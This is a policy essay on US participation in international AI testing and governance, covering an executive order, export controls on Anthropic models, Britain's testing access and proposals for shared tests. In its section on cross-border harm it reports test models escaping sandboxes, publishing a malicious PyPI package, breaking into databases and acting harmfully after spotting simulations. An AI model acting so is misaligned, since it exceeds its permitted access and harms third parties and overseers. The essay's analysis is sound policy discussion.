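The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complains that Chinese companies have influenced some international efforts by "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". A government worried about such influence has good reason to be careful about who sits on an international body. But the plan also supports cooperation among like-minded nations, so the complaint does not apply to a body made up of allies.

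The second part of the administration's case is harder to answer. Trump has warned repeatedly that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Any threshold based on capability affects the leader first. Juniper might cross it in March and spend months under review while a Chinese competitor half a year behind kept working. A ban on training above some limit would be worse for the leader, because everyone else could catch up to the limit. Inspections might also expose American secrets to rivals.

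How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. An indefinite halt could eliminate a six-month lead, but two weeks of testing would reduce it only slightly, and developers already do many of the same tests themselves.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* replies that the race is itself a danger to the United States. As one country approached superintelligence, the other would have a strong incentive to cripple the leader's programme by any means, including military force. A lead is less valuable if it makes an attack more likely. This argument depends on both governments seeing superintelligence coming and believing that second place was intolerable. If they did, a verification agreement could make both safer, but only if it reliably caught cheating.

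China's public position also weakens the claim that global rules are a trap for Americans alone. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position, as Gold notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). But China risks very little by supporting oversight as long as American opposition blocks it.

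### Control by foreign institutions

The third argument is that a global body would weaken American self-government. If an American regulator makes a bad decision, the company affected can sue and voters can elect a different Congress, but neither can do much about an international board. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also warned that when governments centralise power in the name of safety, they make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

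He told other countries that international efforts are either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By this reasoning, a body is useless unless it has power, and any power it has takes decisions away from citizens. He argued from principle and gave no example of an international agency abusing its control over a technology.

Civil aviation is a counterexample to the dilemma, because ICAO's standards are far from symbolic even though national authorities apply them. The dilemma is much more persuasive against an international body with the power to approve models, since that body could override American voters.

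In September 2025 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that Kratsios had misrepresented the organisation's work. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him saying that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", with UN bodies only providing places to cooperate. This fairly defends the panel and the Dialogue, but it does not cover the institution suggested in the Call for Control or the treaties that could halt training.

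Other critics say national control cannot deal with dangers from abroad. Spain's delegate told the General Assembly after the vote on the panel that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone. Nonzero gives the example of a pandemic that begins with a biological weapon made in another country with AI's help. Full control over American companies would not protect Americans from that. An international body would protect them only if it could reach the country where the weapon was made, so the example supports broad membership more than a club of allies.

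The accountability argument also looks different from outside the United States. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that a few countries and companies held immense power over everyone else, and that a global framework was needed to limit the consequences, according to a United Nations transcript. By Kratsios's own figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. These users cannot vote for Congress, and Australians had no vote on OpenAI's safeguards before one of its agents got into their government's health statistics.

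### Buying instead of restricting

The fourth argument supports American exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios argues that a country has sovereignty over AI when it owns and uses the best available technology for its own purposes. In his view, it does not need to build every component itself and should not wait until it can.

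Helberg defines "innovation sovereignty" as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Countries would specialise and trade with partners they trust, and their governments would create the conditions for entrepreneurs and researchers to work. The idea is partly an answer to European plans for technological independence, and it makes buying from American companies look like a form of independence.

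To support the offer, Kratsios announced a new World Bank fund and said that several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, had started programmes to help developing countries pay for American AI. A Tech Prosperity Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help install it. He also said that industry benchmarks showed American services to be more capable and better value in nearly every application. A country that cannot afford a data centre may well gain more from a loan than from a seat on a standards committee.

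But a country can buy American technology and also take part in international cooperation. Airlines worldwide buy Boeing aircraft, and their governments belong to ICAO. A government that runs its tax office or hospitals on an American model has more reason to want independent tests of that model. More than 20 countries support the AI Opportunity initiative, according to Landau, while 117 voted to appoint the UN panel. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many governments want both.

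Buyers mainly object to depending on a supplier. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in 2025 that AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly", and warned of new forms of dependency. Kratsios assures buyers that American companies will build their infrastructure and then "it's yours". Yet Business Standard reports that in November the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers. There may be good security reasons for the restriction, but it shows that Washington can set conditions on American technology after the sale.

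### Movement on domestic rules

Trump's tone on the risks of AI changed during the autumn. In mid-September he resisted calls from Altman and Amodei for a coordinated slowdown among leading developers (Kahn, *Push for AI regulation mounts*, 2026). On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

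All of this concerns what the United States does at home. The Force is an American task force under an American official. Trump's condition for guardrails is that they not restrain American companies so much that the United States loses the race, and other countries have no part in deciding that. He rejected a "globalist scheme" eight days after the "hoax" remark, when he was dismissing the risks, and he rejected international regulation again in Shenzhen about two weeks after accepting guardrails. He was still unwilling to let an international body write rules for AI, even though he had become more willing to admit that some are needed.

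The change could still matter abroad, because if the United States required its own tests, its officials could compare them with other countries' tests.

### The Miami summit

Trump will host the G20's leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. One of the summit's themes is "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). By July Washington had cut back the year's agenda, and sources were describing the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi, as Patrick reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026).

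The G20 summit has almost no chance of creating a new AI institution, because its host opposes such institutions and it decides by consensus. It could, however, endorse the American request not to create any. Stan argues that governments use the G20's agreed language to justify their domestic policies, and that a sentence in that language about international oversight would be harder to undo than a speech.

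Britain would be affected first, because it takes over the G20 presidency after Miami and Miliband has promised to make the control of AI central to the group's discussions. If the leaders reject new institutions in their text, Britain will have to begin by asking them to reconsider something they have just signed. If the text does not mention the subject, Britain will be free to make any proposal, but it will still need American agreement.

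## The case for American testing first and allies second

The United States could test American models at home first, then share access and methods with partners it chooses, as a middle course between joining a global body and refusing them all. This is closer to what the government already does than any proposal for a new institution is. A senior official told Politico in September 2026 that American review comes first "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

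### Why test at home first

The most concrete reason is that testing at home first gives American defenders time to prepare. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers and defenders alike, so it matters who gets it first. If a power company can use the model for a month before criminals can, it can fix many of the flaws in its own software. The official told Politico that the White House wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared new models with partners.

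Advance notice works well against hacking but much less well against other dangers. A month would not be enough to protect a population from a new pathogen, or to solve the problem of a model that deceives its overseers. The value of advance notice is also no reason to make British hospitals wait for protection, since criminals attack them too. The usual answer is that an unreleased model could leak from each extra organisation that holds it, though the size of that risk depends on how the testing works.

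Secrecy is a second reason for the United States to test models itself first. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects classified American networks, can build tests from flaws and attack methods it would never publish. Because these tests are secret, developers cannot train their models on them, and the United States could not share them with a body that included Russia or China. But secrecy is a poor reason to exclude Britain, which has shared signals intelligence with the United States since the 1940s.

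Another argument for starting with American testing is that an international agency could hardly certify national regulators, as Belfield proposes, if the country with most of the leading developers had no capable tester of its own. Anthropic hopes its work with American agencies will offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination", as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). However, UK AISI already has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That gap is a good reason to build up the American centre, but not to make British testers wait in the meantime.

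### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order behind the current American system, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers.

Suppose Juniper's developer takes part. While the model is still in development, the company asks the government whether Juniper is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a certain threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the civilian cybersecurity agency. If Juniper is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The company and the government then choose the other partners together. They might pick a large bank and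 an electricity company, which would use Juniper to search their own systems for flaws before the public release in June.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm that reported flaws are real and distribute patches. It required agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

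None of this lets an official stop Juniper's release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even the 30 days was a compromise. A rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

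The order also has no procedure for allies, although it sets a timetable for American testing. A foreign government or bank could in principle be a trusted partner, but no official has to consider one. Whoever is in charge decides whether to share anything abroad, and no deadline applies.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September. The framework tests for hacking, so it does not seem to cover biological weapons or loss of control. It also applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Exempting open models is odd, because developers cannot recall them after release.

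It is unclear how voluntary the system is. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early partners, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts that the White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. Both could be right in a sense, since companies have good reason to volunteer after what happened to Anthropic in June.

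### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

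On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

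Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries of concern will get an item. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared this could happen in China or Russia.

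The legal basis was shaky, because the department had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Companies had relied on three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can learn a lot by training its own model on a huge number of answers. That reply would probably not be enough, according to the essay, because the same regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

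The danger also seems to have been small. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack as Fable. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. By then a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada had sued, and in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of the House had questioned the new use of export law. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic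 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording is typical of licensing, although an order issued four weeks earlier had expressly not created a licensing requirement.

OpenAI had a similar but quieter experience. The White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

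The June episode showed that an administration that objects to giving foreigners approval power was willing to use something very close to it at home, without a published test or a hearing. Because there was no procedure for allies, the order treated a British bank and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, and wider access had to be negotiated. Within a week Lutnick was leading meetings about it on the sidelines of the G7 summit, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

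Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on at least the first criterion. A scale like this would be good to share with allies, because it contains no secrets and other governments face the same decisions.

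### CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up its testing centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on Biden's instructions. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said then that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By October 2026 it had its present name, which includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

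The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre also evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. But no statute gives it these duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a future administration could drop them. Several bills in Congress would give the centre a basis in statute.

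CAISI is small for its job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Trump's order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There may be good reasons to keep some results secret, especially on hacking. But ABC News gives the example of government car-safety researchers, who publish their crash-test data. People abroad can read that data, but they can use CAISI's unpublished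 evaluations only if Washington shares them.

The White House has also been taking closer control. In October a White House official said three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, according to ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

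Critics fear that political officials could change or bury inconvenient findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It might, but allies would have trouble telling whether a favourable result reflected the model or the White House's wishes. If the centre wants foreign governments to rely on its work, their confidence matters more than the president's attention.

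The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, so the White House would gain a second opinion without losing authority. Allies would still rely on American institutions, but on more than one.

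### Britain loses access and regains it

Britain's experience in the autumn of 2026 is the best evidence so far of how the United States treats its closest partner. UK AISI had earned its access through earlier testing. In April it found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release.

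On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

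The British government was careful in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic, and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The spokesperson added that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

On 24 September, two days after Trump met Burnham at the UN, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners.

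The senior official who spoke to Politico said the policy had been for Americans to review first "with every new frontier model", a claim that is hard to check. UK AISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which fits the policy only if American testers had already finished with them. The request set no public time limit. Under the June order the government gets up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and a similar limit for Britain would have made the delay much easier to accept.

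The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House did not immediately comment. Britain regained its access and kept its wider aims. Its government was preparing to call for international regulation on the day of the news, as Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's next model, and reported some of the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

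The quick reversal suggests that parts of the administration see value in British testing, or at least do not want a quarrel over it. But the White House withdrew and restored Britain's access without any change in American law, and it could reverse itself again.

### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the nearest existing thing to American participation in international vetting. The United States was its first chair and hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the group dropped "Safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

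The Network's members run the same tests and compare results. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean scientists tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model, on general knowledge, answering accurately from a given text, and several languages. Small differences in method changed the scores. The second exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. In the third, in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability.

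Any stronger international body, such as an inspectorate, would need testers who can reproduce one another's results. If two laboratories give the same model different scores, a government can blame the laboratory for a bad result, and setting a threshold will not resolve the dispute.

The United States is now an ordinary member of the Network, represented by CAISSI. Membership requires very little of it. The first exercise used Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no American company had to show an unreleased model to foreigners. The Network is also not part of any UN agency. The administration rejected a UN panel that was equally powerless, so the Network has probably survived partly because its members are a small group of friendly governments.

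That could change if the Network became more ambitious. The Next Web notes that Washington could see institutes that depend on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A more immediate problem is that CAISI has less to contribute than it once did. It has few staff and no permanent director, and the government's most important hacking benchmark is classified. The United States can stay a member for years while contributing very little.

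### Washington first, then London

The approach was at its best in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government before telling the public, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026).

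On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies made their announcement three days later, without naming the algorithms or publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards. The American government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

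This is almost exactly what supporters of American testing first have in mind. Defenders of the most sensitive networks got a warning before attackers knew there was anything to look for, and an ally got enough information to check the finding for itself. The British confirmation also helped people who cannot see the methods, because two governments now vouch for the result. A body with 50 members would have found it much harder to keep the details secret.

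It was also an unusually easy case. The companies discovered the weaknesses themselves and chose to report them, so the case is better evidence about sharing warnings than about government testing of models. Sharing a finding is also easier than sharing a model. The US government had a strong reason to tell Britain, since British and American banks exchange encrypted messages every day. If a test had instead shown that a popular American product could escape its developer's control, the government might have been slower to share the finding, because the news would hurt an American company and the flaw might have no quick fix.

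### What allies get

This arrangement depends on American goodwill, which is its main weakness for other countries. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wanted governments to require independent testing.

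A British law would help less than Newton-Rex suggests. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company hand over a model that it sells only at home. If Washington forbade the company to share it, Britain could only refuse to buy. Foreign testers will depend on American cooperation under almost any system. A formal agreement would still help, because it could set a deadline for access and require notice before either side withdrew, neither of which Britain had in September.

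Countries with weaker ties to the United States get even less. The American government and the developers choose the early partners, and they have published no criteria for qualifying. Kenya, for example, helped found the Network but cannot find out what it would have to do to be trusted. Other countries also have no say in which dangers the American framework covers. It concentrates on hacking, and a government more worried about safeguards failing in its own language has nobody to ask for a test.

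Supporters can fairly reply that other countries get much of the benefit even without a vote. When an American bank uses an early model to find a flaw in common software, the resulting patch protects every hospital that installs it, in any country. A patch can also arrive within a week, much sooner than an international committee would act. The argument is strong for hacking threats, where the remedy is code that anyone can copy. It is weaker for dangers whose remedy is to delay the model, because the country that hosts the developer bears most of the burden of a delay and makes the decision for everyone else.

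A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists could also help. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The proposal concerns American infrastructure companies, but the same criteria could cover foreign institutes with secure laboratories and a record of useful tests. UK AISI would probably qualify at once, and Japan or Kenya would at least know what they needed to build to qualify.

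## The case for American membership

Supporters of American membership think the United States would be safer, or its companies better off, under rules that other countries had also accepted. Some are members of Congress, but the best-known run American AI companies. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can.

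Some supporters of membership want common tests and shared incident reports. Others want binding limits on how companies develop AI, a much larger request that most of the arguments for membership do not support.

### Harm that crosses borders

The simplest argument is that national tests leave gaps. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a failure of a highly capable system could have consequences far beyond the country that developed it. He concludes that safety standards must eventually apply across borders.

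The main evidence is the break-ins by models under test that became known in the summer of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company later found a fourth. In all four Anthropic cases, the company had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

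The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. The model got onto the internet, found a disposable email address and opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

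People worldwide install software from PyPI, so a package like this can do damage in any country. The clearest case of cross-border harm is still the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database.

But these cases do not show that an international body is necessary. The models all came from American developers, so an American law could have required safer testing. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Government testers can also cause accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. An international body that ran its own tests would be another place where this could happen.

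The incidents are better evidence for international reporting. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January, but the company did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has told everyone affected, but for about seven months the victims depended on the company to discover what its model had done.

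Other countries have no right to investigate when an American AI agent breaks into their systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from private American organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates the accident under ICAO's rules, and the countries that registered and built the aircraft can take part. An agreement on AI could give a country such as Australia similar rights after a break-in. Lehane supports making companies promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into, and an American law could extend that duty to victims abroad without such an agreement.

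In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, no country could protect itself by testing only its own models.

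His forecast assumes that models will become more capable without becoming much better behaved. Anthropic's own experiments give some reason to doubt this. When the company recreated a misconfigured hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still alarming for models that can break into companies. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

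### Writing the rules early

An institution's founding countries usually have the most influence over its rules. Altman's proposal for an American-led forum relies on this idea, although he also argued that no single country should dominate the technology, as SiliconANGLE reports. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports a leading role for the federal government in setting common international standards.

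Other governments are already writing rules that affect American companies. OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the code of practice under the EU's AI law, so European officials have some influence over its safety work whether or not the US government takes part. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI is less of a threat because it cannot bind anyone. According to the think tank Brookings, its first session brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July, and the second will be in New York in May 2027.

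Being a founder does not guarantee control, however. The United States helped found the UN and still lost the vote on the scientific panel. It has much more power in the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on the size of each economy. The biggest decisions there need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16%, so it can block them alone. An American president would probably want a similar veto in a vetting body, and other countries would have to decide whether to accept that in return for American participation.

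The United States could also wait, since the members would still want American models and might offer a late entrant good terms. The disadvantages of waiting grow once dozens of countries have put a standard into their laws and their laboratories have built tests around it. But Lehane says the United States needs credible standards at home to lead abroad. Without a binding federal standard, American negotiators would have little to offer other countries as an example.

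### One review instead of three

Companies have a commercial reason to want common tests, because separate national reviews could each become a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* asks for a clear and predictable review process so that safety testing does not become an "unpredictable bottleneck".

Little testing is duplicated yet. American and British testing is voluntary, and European law requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but not to wait for official approval. But suppose all three governments required their own review before Juniper's release. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument.

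Each review includes the same 20 days of tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The Americans add 10 days for classified hacking tests, the British add 5 for their own simulated network attacks, and the Europeans add 15 to check that Juniper's safeguards work in European languages. The American review therefore takes 30 days, the British 25 and the European 35.

| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Total days of testing | Days until release |
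|---|---|---|
| One review after another | 90 | 90 |
| American review first, then the other two together | 90 | 65 |
| American review first, and the others accept its common tests | 50 | 45 |
| All three reviews at once | 90 | 35 |
| All three at once, sharing one set of common tests | 50 | 35 |

If a day of testing costs $100,000, sharing the common tests saves $4 million. That would matter little to OpenAI, though it might matter to a start-up. Delay matters more than money to a large company, but sharing the tests saves no time if the three reviews run at once. It saves 20 days if the Americans insist on going first, as they did in September. Washington could save even more time by letting all the reviewers start together.

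Sharing helps more when a test finds a problem. If the Europeans find a weakness on day 30 and the company changes Juniper's safeguards, all three governments may want to repeat the common tests on the changed model. With shared testing, only one laboratory has to repeat them.

None of this necessarily requires a new institution. Under mutual recognition, governments accept one another's test results and keep their own laws. The United States and the EU already do this with inspections of drug factories. American regulators can rely on a European inspector's report about a factory in Ireland, but they still decide whether Americans may buy the drug. CAISI could similarly run the common tests on Juniper and send the results to the UK and the EU, which would each apply their own threshold.

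Mutual recognition of test results would work well among a few governments that agree on the tests and trust one another's laboratories. The Network's joint exercises are useful preparation. Recognition would cover only the common tests, because Britain could not sensibly rely on a classified American score without knowing what the test measured.

Agreements between pairs of countries also multiply quickly as more countries take part. Three governments need only three, but the 26 countries that had signed the Call for Control by late September would need 325. For a group that large, one body that approves laboratories and settles disputes about their results would be simpler.

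An international vetting body would not have to write the tests itself. OpenAI already works on AI standards through a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also describes Appia, an effort to make safety practices work across companies and jurisdictions. Avoiding duplicate testing is therefore a good reason for the United States, Britain and the EU to recognise one another's tests, but a much weaker reason to create a global agency.

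### Seeing foreign models

Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. The American government will want to know what these models can do. CAISI can download the weights of open models and run its own tests without anyone's permission.

A shared system would be more useful for models that a foreign company has not released or uses only internally, which are also the models most likely to surprise the US government. Amodei's suggestion that states should be able to assess one another's frontier models would cover them, at least if foreign governments honestly declared what their companies had built.

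In return, foreign testers would examine American models, and the United States would at first reveal more than it learned. The exchange would become more attractive as foreign developers caught up, but by then Washington would have less bargaining power. An administration that expects to keep a long lead has little reason to accept this trade, but one that expects the lead to disappear within a few years might want to settle the terms early.

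### Slowing down together

The most ambitious argument is that rivals could slow down together when none of them would do it alone. According to Goldstein, Anthropic wrote in June that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, and a country that does so may lose its lead. A common rule would reduce both risks if everyone followed it.

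Amodei wants the extra time because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He fears this process could move faster than people can understand and control the results. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

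ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports a ranking of possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest. It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. He says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. This would hold if, for example, American models improved by ten points a month on some scale and Chinese models by six. A limit of six points a month would stop the American lead from growing but would not reduce it, and a limit of three would slow both countries and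 still preserve the lead.

Arms inspectors could count missiles, but a speed limit on AI development would need an agreed measure of progress that developers cannot easily manipulate, and none exists. Lehane wants governments to develop common measures, so this part of the case depends on work they have not finished. China would also have to comply, and American officials would have to believe that it was complying.

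Some slowing is possible without an international body. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each company, and Anthropic has committed to that step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, which may require government help because competition law restricts deals between rivals. OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models in September. This shows that one company can stop for a while, but not that it could stop for a year while its competitors continued.

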